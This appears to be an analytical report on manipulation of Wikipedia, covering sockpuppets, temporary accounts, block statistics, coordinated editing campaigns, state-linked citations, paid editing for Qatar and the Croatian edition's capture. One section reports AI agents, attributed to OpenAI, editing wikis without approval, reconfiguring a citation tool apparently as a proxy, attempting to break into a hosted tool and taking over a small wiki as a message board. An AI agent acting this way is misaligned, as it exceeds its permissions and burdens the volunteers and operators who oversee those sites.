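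After the block, someone still has to undo Elm's edits. This is easier than revising what Alder wrote earlier, because editors may revert text that a person added while evading a block without first getting agreement about its content. Text that others have since reworded or built on is difficult to find.

### What temporary accounts changed

Until November 2025, anyone who edited the English edition without logging in left an IP address in the article's public history. If two anonymous edits to the dam article came from the same address, Birch could see that without any special access. On 4 November the edition switched to temporary accounts, which more than a thousand other wikis already used. The history now shows a name such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of the address (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*).

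Administrators, CheckUsers and a group of approved editors can still reveal a temporary account's IP address, according to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts. They can also list every edit that temporary accounts have made from one address or range. Hiding addresses from the public helps protect people whose governments might punish them for editing. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December update that tightened the safeguards on disclosing these addresses and restated that they may be used only to investigate and stop abuse.

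The information still exists, but fewer people can use it. To check for harm, the Wikimedia Foundation compared activity on the first wikis to switch, in 2024, with activity in the same period of 2019 and 2022. It found no significant change in the number of edits or blocks, or in how often editors reverted people who weren't logged in. The only significant change was in the proportion of blocks that administrators placed on IP addresses.

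Volunteers on the English edition nevertheless complained that patrolling had become harder. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey*, a planning page from 2026, staff responded by examining sockpuppet and vandalism reports and working on a tool to reveal clusters of related temporary accounts. The complaints and the earlier figures can both be right, because a volunteer without access to the addresses may take longer to spot a pattern even if the total number of blocks stays the same. The change made no difference to registered accounts such as Elm, because their addresses were never public.

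### Twenty million blocks

Ryan McGrady's study of the English edition's block log tracks this work over the longest period. It covers more than 20 million entries from 2004 to 2024, each with a date, a duration and a stated reason.

Most of these blocks were automated blocks of open proxies, which have increased sharply since 2020, according to the abstract in Bayer and Bri (2026), *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. A proxy relays internet traffic, so a website receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. Administrators run bots that block proxies before anyone has misused them. One of these bots, ST47ProxyBot, has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history. McGrady acknowledged in Techdirt that this sometimes shuts out people who meant no harm.

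McGrady then removed the proxy blocks to study the rest. Vandalism accounted for most blocks in the early years and now accounts for about a quarter. Blocks for promotional editing and sockpuppetry have risen, which McGrady takes as a sign that more people want to influence Wikipedia's content. That is plausible, but better detection would also produce more blocks. Because each block applies to one account, a single ring like Orangemoody can add hundreds.

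Blocks have also become longer on average, and the reasons given for them vaguer. Administrators increasingly cite "disruption", which can mean almost anything that hinders the work. The term is popular partly because it appears in a menu of ready-made reasons. McGrady also attributes these changes to overstretched administrators giving up some openness to save time. This harms newcomers, since people who find a sanction vague or unfair are more likely to leave or resist than to reform.

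The number of administrators on the English edition has fallen since 2011, which makes this reading believable. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of 284 language editions, found that administrator numbers had also declined since 2018 on roughly two-thirds of the highly active editions, though they had held steady or grown on more than half of all those studied. The work is also unevenly shared. For many years the busiest 10% of English administrators made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share dropped to 37%, largely because one prolific administrator's activity changed.

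For premise 2, the most useful figure would be the time between a sockpuppet's first edit and its block. The trends McGrady describes don't include this time, so they can't show whether a smaller workforce has given sockpuppets longer to operate.

### The accounts that rewrote candidates' pages

A case from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how long the delay can be. On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. Mantzarlis (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, published on 25 November by Indicator, an outlet that investigates digital deception.

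The old text called Shah a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working with the other party. 4hgoat replaced this with an account of Shah's part in a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America, and his past support for Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance. A week later the account added that Shah's opponents had called him a socialist, and that he had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries.

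Most of this matched the Republican campaign. The party's congressional committee had called Shah's health plan a "socialist government takeover" and circulated video of the 2019 event. His opponent, Jay Feely, had grouped him with "Democrat socialists like Bernie Sanders" in a speech on 10 September. This doesn't establish that the party was connected to the accounts, since a supporter who had watched the advertisements could have written the same text.

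Some form of the rewritten text stayed up until 8 October, when an administrator restored the earlier wording. The article had about 10,800 views in that time, or roughly 600 a day. Administrators have since blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Technical data showed that some shared devices and locations. Others were identifiable because they tried to restore the same text minutes or hours after earlier accounts were blocked for doing so.

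Nine of the 13 accounts made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races in the ten weeks before the election. Together they averaged little more than two edits a day, which one person could manage in their spare time. Most were attempts to change the pages of candidates in five Republican-held districts that the Democrats hoped to win. The total includes attempts that failed, so it doesn't measure how much slanted text readers saw.

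The slanted rewrite of the Shah article stayed up for 17 days, compared with a median of a few minutes for obvious vandalism. It was harder to recognise as a problem because a patroller who checked would have found that the panel had taken place. To see the slant, the patroller had to compare the new section with the deleted one and ask why the word "moderate" had been removed. This fits the finding by Formisano and colleagues that problematic edits to politicians' pages can last when they don't look risky.

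Editors restored the old wording almost four weeks before election day, without having to prove who ran the accounts. But most people who read the article during those 17 days would have had no reason to return and see the correction, and a training snapshot taken on 1 October could have preserved the rewrite. The case supports a limited version of premise 2. A few accounts could change a congressional candidate's article for weeks at a useful time, but they couldn't make their version permanent.

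### Why the caught cases don't reveal the missed ones

It would be a mistake to infer from this case that Wikipedia usually catches sockpuppets within a few weeks. If administrators catch a proportion p of all sockpuppet operations, then

total operations = operations caught / p

*How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who each ran two or more accounts deceptively. If Wikipedia catches 90% of such people, there have been about 31,000. If it catches 10%, there have been 280,000. Studying the people it caught more closely wouldn't reveal what share it catches. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because investigators are most likely to catch those who leave the clearest evidence. For the same reason, we can't assume that uncaught operations last about as long as caught ones did.

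Some operations last far longer than the midterm accounts did. In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot exposed what Mantzarlis describes as a decade-long effort by Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, to have a contractor edit Wikipedia deceptively for its clients. Portland told *The Guardian* that its policy was to strictly follow the guidelines on all social media platforms. Wilmot had human sources and corroborated their accounts with Wikipedia's public records. Because operations can run this long before they are exposed, any count of those active in 2026 will be incomplete for years.

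A second, independent search would allow a rough estimate. Suppose volunteers find 100 operations, journalists working from leaked invoices find 50, and 25 are on both lists. The volunteers caught half of those the journalists found, so if they also caught half of all operations, the total is about 200. The formula is

estimated total = (found by volunteers × found by journalists) / found by both

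The weakness is the assumption that the searches are independent. If careless operators are more likely to appear on both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Researchers could instead plant false accounts and count how many of them volunteers catch, but that would deceive the volunteers and add to their work.

### Edits by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, often by using websites and other software. Wikipedia permits automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents had edited its wikis without seeking approval, and that it believed OpenAI had operated them.

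Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement on the edits at length. Almost all of the edits were tests in "sandboxes", pages set aside for practice. None were propaganda, and none appeared on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation considered these changes potentially malicious and believed the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites.

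Agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Their millions of automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate. OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record, which published Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

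This episode is therefore not evidence that AI agents have slanted an article, but it does bear on how well Wikipedia could detect them if they tried. The Foundation warned that agents might make many misleading edits, which volunteers would have to find and undo. The midterm accounts made 163 edits in ten weeks, and an agent could make that many in an afternoon. Such a burst would probably attract attention, but the same number of edits spread over many articles might not. McGrady expects administrators to respond to agents by preemptively blocking more proxies, which would also stop more legitimate newcomers.

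A worse case on another wiki took months to detect. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a little-known German programming wiki unconnected to the German Wikipedia, and used it as a message board. Researchers didn't discover the activity until late August. They catalogued 14,666 edits made under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. Wikipedia has far more people watching its pages, but the Foundation began its own investigation only after reports of agents breaking into other sites, months after the outage in May.

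## Coordinated editing campaigns

Several people who plan their edits together can influence a discussion as much as one person with sockpuppets. CheckUser probably won't detect them, because each account has its own owner and internet connection. Such groups matter a great deal for premise 2, that small groups can steer Wikipedia's process, but they are hard to distinguish from people who simply agree.

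### Coordination and shared opinion

A coordinated campaign is editing by several people who follow a shared plan, whether or not it breaks Wikipedia's rules. Alder and Cedar may both blame the operator of the Varnholt Dam, watch the same articles and revert Birch within minutes of each other without ever having been in contact. They are coordinating only if they plan their edits together, for example by agreeing who will revert next.

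The best evidence of coordination is a record of planning outside Wikipedia, such as chat messages that assign pages to people. Evidence of payment from a common source is nearly as good, since an invoice can show who wanted the edits. Investigators often have only the public edit history. They then look at whether accounts edit the same pages at about the same time and support each other in votes, though like-minded strangers can do both without coordinating.

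Suppose 30 strangers all think that the owners of failed dams are punished too lightly. Each has a Wikipedia watchlist, a page that lists recent changes to articles they have chosen. One evening a newspaper runs a story about the Varnholt Dam, and someone adds it to the dam's Wikipedia article. A dozen of the strangers see the change on their watchlists and edit the article within the hour. The edit history now shows a burst of edits that nobody coordinated.

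Voting can mislead in the same way. Suppose each stranger, deciding alone, votes against the owners 95% of the time. The chance that any two of them vote the same way is

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

so they agree about 90% of the time without exchanging a message. If five of the 30 leaned just as strongly towards the owners, average agreement between pairs would fall to about 67%. An investigator who compared the two groups might suspect the first of collusion, when the only difference is who belongs to it.

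Behaviour that shared opinion doesn't explain is better evidence of coordination. For example, people who have never edited about dams might all join an obscure discussion within an hour, or editors might vote against positions they argued for a month earlier.

### Sponsors and rules

States, companies and advocacy groups all organise editing, and each can do it within the rules or against them.

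| Sponsor | Within the rules | Against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| State or public body | Openly offers material from its archives | Has agents edit secretly on its behalf |
| Company | Discloses its interest and proposes corrections on the talk page | Hires an undisclosed contractor to remove criticism |
| Advocacy group | Teaches volunteers to edit and to follow the policies | Privately tells members which votes to join |

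Coordinated editing can be entirely open. Bri and colleagues reported in 2026 that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had signed an agreement with the Swedish and British Wikimedia chapters to contribute content about food and farming. They also described a clumsy commercial effort after a deadly train collision in Jakarta involving a Green SM taxi. Anonymous editors removed the company's name from the article, and one wrote in the edit summary that a superior had ordered it. Other editors restored the text, and administrators blocked the accounts.

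State campaigns can be harder to attribute. According to The Insider's *Wiki Wars*, the Wikimedia Foundation blocked 16 users in 2022 for edits that benefited the Saudi government, including changes to the article on the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

The animal-welfare volunteers, by contrast, give other editors no misconduct to report, since they add accurate, sourced passages.

### ADL's study of 30 editors

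ADL's March 2025 study *Editing for Hate*, produced with the research and philanthropy group Builders for Tomorrow, alleges that at least 30 editors worked together to slant the English edition against Israel. They had revised more than 10,000 articles on Israel, the conflict or similar topics, with over a million edits between them. The evidence for the alleged coordination comes mainly from public edit histories.

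ADL chose the 30 editors by calculating the shortest times between different editors' changes to pages about Israel, Jews or the Palestinians. It then picked three comparison groups of 30: the most active editors of the "Gaza war" article, the most active editors of the article on China-United States relations, and a random selection from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors.

| Measure | ADL's 30 | Gaza war | China–US | Random |
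|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk page messages in which one member mentioned another, past 12 months | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past 12 months | 19,605 | 16,063 | 815 | 42 |
| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past 10 years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |

ADL also examined votes on whether to keep or delete articles. The 30 editors it focused on had voted on 5,745 articles, compared with 1,165 for the Gaza war group. When these 30 editors voted on the same article, they agreed 90% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the Gaza war group. The 30 editors tended to vote to keep articles such as "Nakba denial" and to delete ones such as "Jerusalem Light Rail stabbing".

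The Wikimedia Foundation rejected the conclusions. It told the Washington Examiner that its initial review had found them "not supported" by ADL's own data, and that it was doing a more detailed analysis. In a statement carried by ABC 17 News, it called some of the claims "unsupported and problematic" and regretted that ADL had not asked it for context. Neither statement explains where ADL's analysis fails, but the published figures show several problems.

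The first problem is circular reasoning. ADL selected people because they edited close together, then presented the short gaps between their edits as evidence of coordination. Any group selected this way would score highly, including the 30 strangers with their watchlists.

Two of the comparison groups are also of little use. Thirty people chosen at random from all of Wikipedia will rarely edit the same page, as ADL acknowledges. The Gaza war group is the fairest comparison, and the gap there is much smaller. Over the past 12 months, the editors ADL suspects made about 22% more edits within an hour of each other than that group did. Over ten years they made 56% more, but ADL also reports that they made at least twice as many edits in total as the comparison groups. If that ratio holds for the Gaza war group, a smaller share of the suspected editors' edits came within an hour of another member's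 than in the Gaza war group.

The messages are harder to dismiss, since the 30 editors in ADL's group mentioned each other four times as often as the Gaza war group did. ADL's summary puts the difference at "as much as 18x", but the detailed results give ratios of about 4, 28 and 168. All the messages were on public talk pages, where editors are supposed to discuss their disagreements. A mention could be a request for help, a reply or a complaint. The 30 editors form 435 possible pairs, so 1,012 messages is a little over two per pair in a year. People who have worked on the same subject for a decade might easily write that many.

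The voting figures resemble those of the imaginary dam editors. ADL's group may have agreed 90% of the time because nearly everyone in it held the same views, while the Gaza war group included people from both sides. ADL also found that some editors in its group worked in blocks of six to eight hours on two days it charted, and suggested they might have been paid. A retired or very committed volunteer could keep the same hours, and ADL produced no evidence of payment.

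ADL's examples of specific edits are stronger evidence, though mostly of slant. In October 2023, an editor moved the sentence about governments that designate Hamas a terrorist group from the second paragraph of the "Hamas" article's introduction to near the end of the fourth. The next month, one of the 30 editors removed citations to several peer-reviewed studies from "Palestinian political violence". Readers can check these changes without assuming that the editors coordinated.

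The article on Zionism is the closest example of a group working together. Several of the 30, including six whom the Arbitration Committee later barred from the subject, helped rewrite the introduction, which now states that Zionists wanted a state with "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". Others tried to restore the earlier wording. In February 2025 an administrator who had not been involved in the subject barred editors from reopening the question for 12 months. A committed group may therefore need to win only once, because the ordinary rules for ending disputes then protect its text. But this group also had to satisfy an outsider, and it might have done so with good sources.

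A scholar of fascism raised a different objection in The Forward, pointing to ADL's advocacy for Israel and fearing that its accusations would discourage editors or push Wikipedia's governing bodies into expelling more of them. ADL's politics are a good reason to check its work closely, but they don't make its counts wrong. ADL itself distinguished the editors it suspected from the Gaza war group, whose members it accepted were mostly editing in good faith. Its figures show a very active and like-minded group, but they don't establish whether the group had a plan.

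The journalist Ashley Rindsberg made a similar accusation against about 40 editors in October 2024. In Pirate Wires (2025), he described the committee's ban of six of them as a ban on people "who engaged in coordinated editing". Most of the misconduct reported in that case doesn't require coordination, so the bans don't establish whether the editors coordinated.

### Tech for Palestine and pro-Israel campaigns

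The case against Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian advocacy coalition, rests on better evidence because someone leaked its members' conversations. In September 2024 the news outlet Jewish Insider reported that a group from the coalition was using the chat platform Discord to plan its work on what members called the "Wikipedia front". They listed pages to edit, asked each other for particular changes and shared instructional videos. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) later published the channel's large dossier, which the Arbitration Committee had missed in its email.

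The committee first received a formal request for a case in autumn 2024. *Open letter to WMF about court case breaks one thousand signatures* (Bluerasberry, Bri and QuicoleJR, 2024) reported that the request alleged "ongoing coordination" through the Discord group and a private mailing list. The arbitrators declined to open a public case but reviewed the evidence privately and sanctioned three people that December.

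The campaign was planned, but how much it achieved is still disputed. The 2024 investigation conservatively estimated 260 edits to 114 articles. In 2026, the Israeli outlet Ynetnews claimed that Tech for Palestine "employs dozens of senior editors" who had changed about 10,000 articles, nearly 90 times as many. ADL gave the same figure for the work of the 30 editors it identified over ten years, so Ynetnews may have merged two groups that overlap only partly, if at all. Bri and colleagues noted that the Ynetnews article gave little space to how Wikipedia handles violations.

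The lower figure probably understates the channel's influence, because 20 people who join one request for comment can change an article's content without editing it. Even so, 260 edits across 114 articles average little more than two per article.

Pro-Israel groups have organised in similar ways for longer. In 2008 the website The Electronic Intifada published emails from a campaign by the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America (CAMERA), a pro-Israel media monitor. Volunteers were to edit unrelated subjects until the community made them administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. The plan was more ambitious than the Discord group's reported activities, but it collapsed before any volunteer became an administrator.

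In 2010, two Israeli right-wing groups, the Yesha Council and My Israel, openly ran a course on editing Wikipedia from a Zionist point of view. Naftali Bennett, then the council's director and later Israel's prime minister, said they wanted only "to show the other side". A Palestinian journalists' leader responded by calling on Palestinian institutions to do the same. Wikipedia allows people to teach others to edit, but a course that told students to ignore its neutrality policy would be teaching them to break the rules.

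Other pro-Israel cases involved employees of advocacy groups. In 2013 administrators barred an online editor for NGO Monitor from editing about the conflict after he concealed his employer and misused a second account. In 2023 the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank, confirmed that one of its staff had used sockpuppets on Hebrew Wikipedia. The pro-Israel campaign that led to the three bans in early 2024 targeted articles on human shields and Israeli military raids, and one participant urged others to vote to delete or merge an article that called the Gaza war a genocide.

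Most of the well-documented coordination came to light through leaks. An editor told The Insider how 24 users of the Russian edition had organised edits in 2009 about the conflict between Azerbaijan and Armenia. An Armenian got into the group's mailing list and published its contents. A small group whose members trust each other and write nothing down would leave no evidence except the kind of edit history that ADL analysed.

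### Influence through citations

A campaign can also work by supplying sources. Wikipedia requires a published source for disputed claims, so a group with its own news sites can publish a claim there and wait for an editor to cite it. The editor may not know who runs the site, and the version of the article used to train a model usually omits the footnote.

The Pravda network is a collection of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated, for audiences in more than 80 countries and regions. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst to search Wikipedia for links to these sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922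 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together nearly four-fifths of the total. The English edition, which has about seven million articles, had 133.

DFRLab treated bursts of new links and similar biographies in several languages as signs of a strategy. But bursts can follow the news, and people who translate an article usually copy its footnotes. The study counted links without identifying who had added them. On the Ukrainian edition, many of the articles containing the links were about Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion". The editors who wrote them were hardly promoting the Kremlin's account of the war, and may have used the sites for local news or for reports by Russian officials.

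The same study shows how people can cite a propaganda site to refute it. DFRLab also examined 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on the social network X) that linked to the Pravda network. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated.

The network can reach training data without Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers about two billion pages, so this is still a tiny share, but the articles could make up a larger share of the archive's pages on some obscure subject.

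DFRLab also gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of known articles to see whether it could continue them. It reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. The model couldn't reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The Pravda network remains untested because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. The test also doesn't show whether a model believes the articles it can reproduce.

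The Jerusalem Post found 78,665 links in four Wikipedia editions to media that it classed as connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guards or the Iranian state. The Persian edition had 52,989, the English 17,557, the Arabic 7,341 and the Spanish 778. The newspaper's reporters compiled a list of 21 domains using sanctions lists, academic work and Wikipedia's own discussions of sources. They then used Wikipedia's software to find every article that linked to those domains, a search that anyone with the list can repeat.

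The newspaper's higher figures are much less reliable. It estimated 157,330 citations after allowing for deleted edits, and a maximum of 275,327 after including "indirect influence". Those are almost exactly 2 and 3.5 times the original count, which suggests that somebody chose the multipliers rather than measuring them. The newspaper also claimed that 10 to 20 accounts could control key articles on the Persian edition, which a count of links cannot show.

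A link count also doesn't show how an article uses a source. Suppose the dam operator issued a press release. One article might cite it for the height of the dam, another for the operator's denial, and a third for a false claim about when the crack appeared. Each counts as one citation, but only the third misleads readers. On the English edition, the article with the most links to Iranian state-linked media was a list of military equipment made in Iran. Others near the top were about the COVID-19 pandemic in Iran, the actor Shahab Hosseini and a season of Iranian football. Some of these could still contain propaganda, such as exaggerated claims about missiles in the list of weapons, but a football score probably comes from a state agency because it covers football.

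The Jerusalem Post accepts that some of the citations may be legitimate, and that an accurate report can still have a slanted framing. Its other evidence of coordination is that suspicious edits were concentrated between 8am and 6pm Tehran time. Government employees could have made them during office hours, but ordinary Iranians are also awake then. ADL's count of sources has a similar weakness. ADL criticised the 30 editors it examined for citing PalestineRemembered.com, an anti-Zionist site, but the page they cited most was a table of village statistics from 1945. The site may be a poor source, but copying a population figure from it is different from copying its opinions.

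To measure influence, researchers would need to read a random sample of the citations alongside the sentences they support. They could then count how many sentences were false or one-sided, and how many repeated the state outlet's claim without attribution. Nobody has published such a sample for the Iranian or the Russian links.

### Paid editing for Qatar

The evidence on Qatar is better because reporters had both the edits and accounts from people who knew about the arrangement. Qatar was a client of Portland Communications, the London public relations firm in the sockpuppet case. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* summarises the original investigation, published in January 2026. Six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work said that Qatar began asking for changes after it won the right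 to host the 2022 football World Cup. Critics were then drawing attention to the deaths of migrant workers building the stadiums.

Some edits added caveats to critical press coverage or buried it beneath more favourable material. Others obscured a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before, and one former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." Portland therefore used a middleman this time.

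Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, a summary of *The Guardian*'s coverage, places the alleged edits between 2016 and 2024. A company called Web3 Consulting made many of the edits up to 2021. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau.

Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli on why such modest changes are worth paying for. Editors easily spot blatant changes, he said, but small edits "make narratives seem credible precisely because they are hardly noticeable". This supports premise 2 more strongly than the Discord case does, because a few people with money apparently kept influencing articles for years without having to win a public argument.

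Elon Musk later cited the investigation in an attack on Wikipedia, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism objected that he was using its work for his own purposes. The Bureau believed it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia. This fits its findings, because Portland's contractor mostly changed the order and emphasis of material and had little need to invent facts.

Suspicions of paid editing are difficult to prove without information from insiders. In 2025 The San Francisco Standard reported that an unidentified editor was removing criticism from the article on the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie. Smallbones, Bri and Kolbe noted in *US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks* (2025) that this editor was credited with writing 54.5% of the article but had made only two edits. Experts thought the changes looked deliberate, but the edit history couldn't show who, if anyone, had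 paid for them.

### The US House inquiry

On 27 August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the US House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. They said they wanted to understand the role of foreign individuals and people at academic institutions, and how Wikipedia had responded (House Oversight Committee, *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia*, 2025). Their letter (House Oversight Committee, 2025) relied on ADL's report on the 30 editors and on Châtelet's *Exposing Pravda* (2025), an article based on DFRLab's work.

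Comer and Mace asked the Wikimedia Foundation to provide records from 1 January 2023 onwards by 10 September. They wanted anything it held on possible coordination by states, universities or other organised groups, its analyses of bias about antisemitism and Israel, and Wikipedia's policies on neutrality and discipline. They also requested the Arbitration Committee's records, including those of every dispute about editors' conduct. The most contentious request was for "identifying and unique characteristics" of editors the committee had acted against, such as names, IP addresses and activity logs.

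That last request goes well beyond foreign influence. It would cover editors on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and those the committee sanctioned in 2023 over the history of Jews in Poland. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, members of Congress from both parties had already raised concerns about anti-Israel bias and asked for data on disputes, reverts and administrators' actions. That data would help to show whether Wikipedia enforces its rules, and editors' home addresses would add little to it.

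Smallbones and colleagues reported that a spokesperson first told *The Hill* that the Foundation was reviewing the request and welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions. Larry Sanger was glad about the inquiry and alleged that federal employees were being paid to edit Wikipedia. *The Signpost* asked him for evidence, received none, and found only minor cases of federal employees making edits.

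Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argued that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Comer and Mace cited a House rule that lets their committee investigate "any matter" at "any time", but a House rule cannot override the First Amendment. Congress does have wide power to gather information for possible laws, so Techdirt's objection is much stronger against the demand for editors' identities than against the request for policies, which Wikipedia already publishes.

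Volunteers have reason to fear exposure. The Insider reports that Saudi Arabia sentenced one editor to 32 years in prison and another to eight. A court in Belarus sentenced another editor to two years, citing edits about government censorship and protesters the authorities had killed. In India, the Foundation disclosed users' details to a court during a defamation case. American editors mainly risk harassment and losing their jobs. Common Dreams' *GOP Investigation Pressures Wikipedia to Reveal Identities of Editors* connected the investigation to a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to "identify and target" editors.

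A request for editors' names can discourage volunteers even if the Foundation never hands them over. Molly White, who spent six years on the Arbitration Committee, warned that such threats make its members' work much harder whether or not anyone follows through. That could weaken one of the main defences against coordinated campaigns, since the committee depends on volunteers willing to report the campaigns and judge the evidence.

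In late October 2025, about six weeks after the deadline, Mace's press assistant told JNS that the Foundation was "engaging" with the committee but had not produced the required documents. Bri and colleagues discussed the letter again in May 2026 but mentioned no further step by the committee. It is unclear whether the Foundation has since supplied any records or the inquiry is still active in December 2026. The current House's term ends on 3 January 2027, and a new committee would then have to decide whether to renew the request.

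## Why language editions disagree

A group that wants to change English Wikipedia has to contend with thousands of other editors, but most editions have far fewer. The Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month in the years after 2016, and a small group of administrators controlled it for about a decade. Such a group can affect every article in its language, and possibly what chatbots tell speakers of that language.

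Two editions diverge when their articles on the same subject state incompatible facts, or when one omits or plays down something the other treats as important. Suppose the Varnholt Dam has articles in two languages, and the operator had a month's warning according to one but only a day's according to the other. At least one must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which, or whether anyone meant to mislead.

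Some disagreement arises without any dispute. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a check of 700 facts sampled from the English edition. An AI system flagged 44 that might contradict something elsewhere in the same edition, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The rate in history articles was 17.7%, mostly because of mismatched numbers, though that figure must come from a small part of the sample. If one edition contradicts itself this often, two editions written by different people will also contradict each other.

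### Four causes of divergence

Language editions disagree partly because their editors write for different readers and use different sources. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, counted 5.4 million research papers cited by articles in 36 editions. About 2.3 million of them are not cited in the English edition. An editor who reads Polish or Korean scholarship may reach a different conclusion from one who doesn't, even if both follow the rules.

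National loyalty matters too, at least in articles about war. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) compared articles on 158 wars since 1900 in 20 editions. They translated the articles into English and scored each verb for how much power and initiative it implies for the people involved. "Defeated", for example, implies much more power for its subject than "survived" does.

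When an edition's language community had fought in a war, its articles tended to portray the two sides differently. Some editions made their own side look more powerful and others less. When the community had not taken part, the accounts were much alike across languages. A low power score may reflect modesty, but editors can also flatter their own side by portraying it as a victim. The scores suggest that editions diverge most where their readers have something at stake, but they don't measure accuracy.

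Editions also disagree because their rules differ. All editions share a few basic principles, but each community writes its own policies, chooses its own administrators and decides which sources to trust. The Insider attributes the Persian edition's heavy use of Iranian state media to votes on sources by that edition's editors. An article can therefore follow its own edition's rules and still contradict its English counterpart.

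Governance capture means that a small group controls an edition's administration and uses it to dictate the content. Neglect is the opposite problem, where nobody maintains the content. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) gives the example of the Seven Summits, the highest mountain on each continent. The Chinese, Italian and German articles list the same seven mountains but give different death rates for them. The editors probably have no agenda here and copied figures in different years or from different books.

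One way to tell the causes apart is to look at what happens to an editor who disagrees. Suppose Birch edits the edition that says "a month", changing it to "a day" and citing the historian's book.

| Cause | What probably happens to Birch's correction |
|---|---|
| Different readers and sources | Other editors argue with Birch and cite good sources of their own |
| Different rules | They reject it under a written rule, which Birch can propose to change |
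| Governance capture | Administrators undo it and may block Birch, who has nobody independent to appeal to |
| Neglect | It stays, because nobody objects |

The articles on the October 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza show why this test is needed. According to The Insider, the English and Russian articles give both the Palestinian account of an Israeli strike and Israel's argument that a local group's rocket landed in the car park. The Arabic article is titled "Baptist Hospital Massacre", blames Israel outright, and gives a higher death toll that comes only from sources Hamas controls. Most Arabic-speaking editors may sincerely read the evidence that way, or administrators may be blocking those who don't. The wording fits either explanation, so an investigator would have to find out how the edition has treated people who tried to add Israel's account.

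The test can miss capture if the people in charge disguise blocks as ordinary enforcement, or if editors have given up and left little trace. So it helps to check whether appeals ever succeed and whether any administrator has ever lost the job.

### How a small group captured the Croatian edition

The best-documented capture took place on Croatian Wikipedia between about 2011 and 2020. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed 15 people in 2022 for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*. The interviewees included editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, as well as stewards, who are elected volunteers with powers across all editions.

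The edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, the new group's leader was practically the only active "bureaucrat", Wikipedia's term for someone who can appoint and remove administrators, so promotion depended on knowing the right people.

A second leader then built a personal following and ran private channels on Discord and Telegram. He installed friendly administrators and two CheckUsers, whose job is to detect sockpuppets. The CheckUsers belonged to the group that was using sockpuppets, and one of them later fabricated data to support a claim of innocence.

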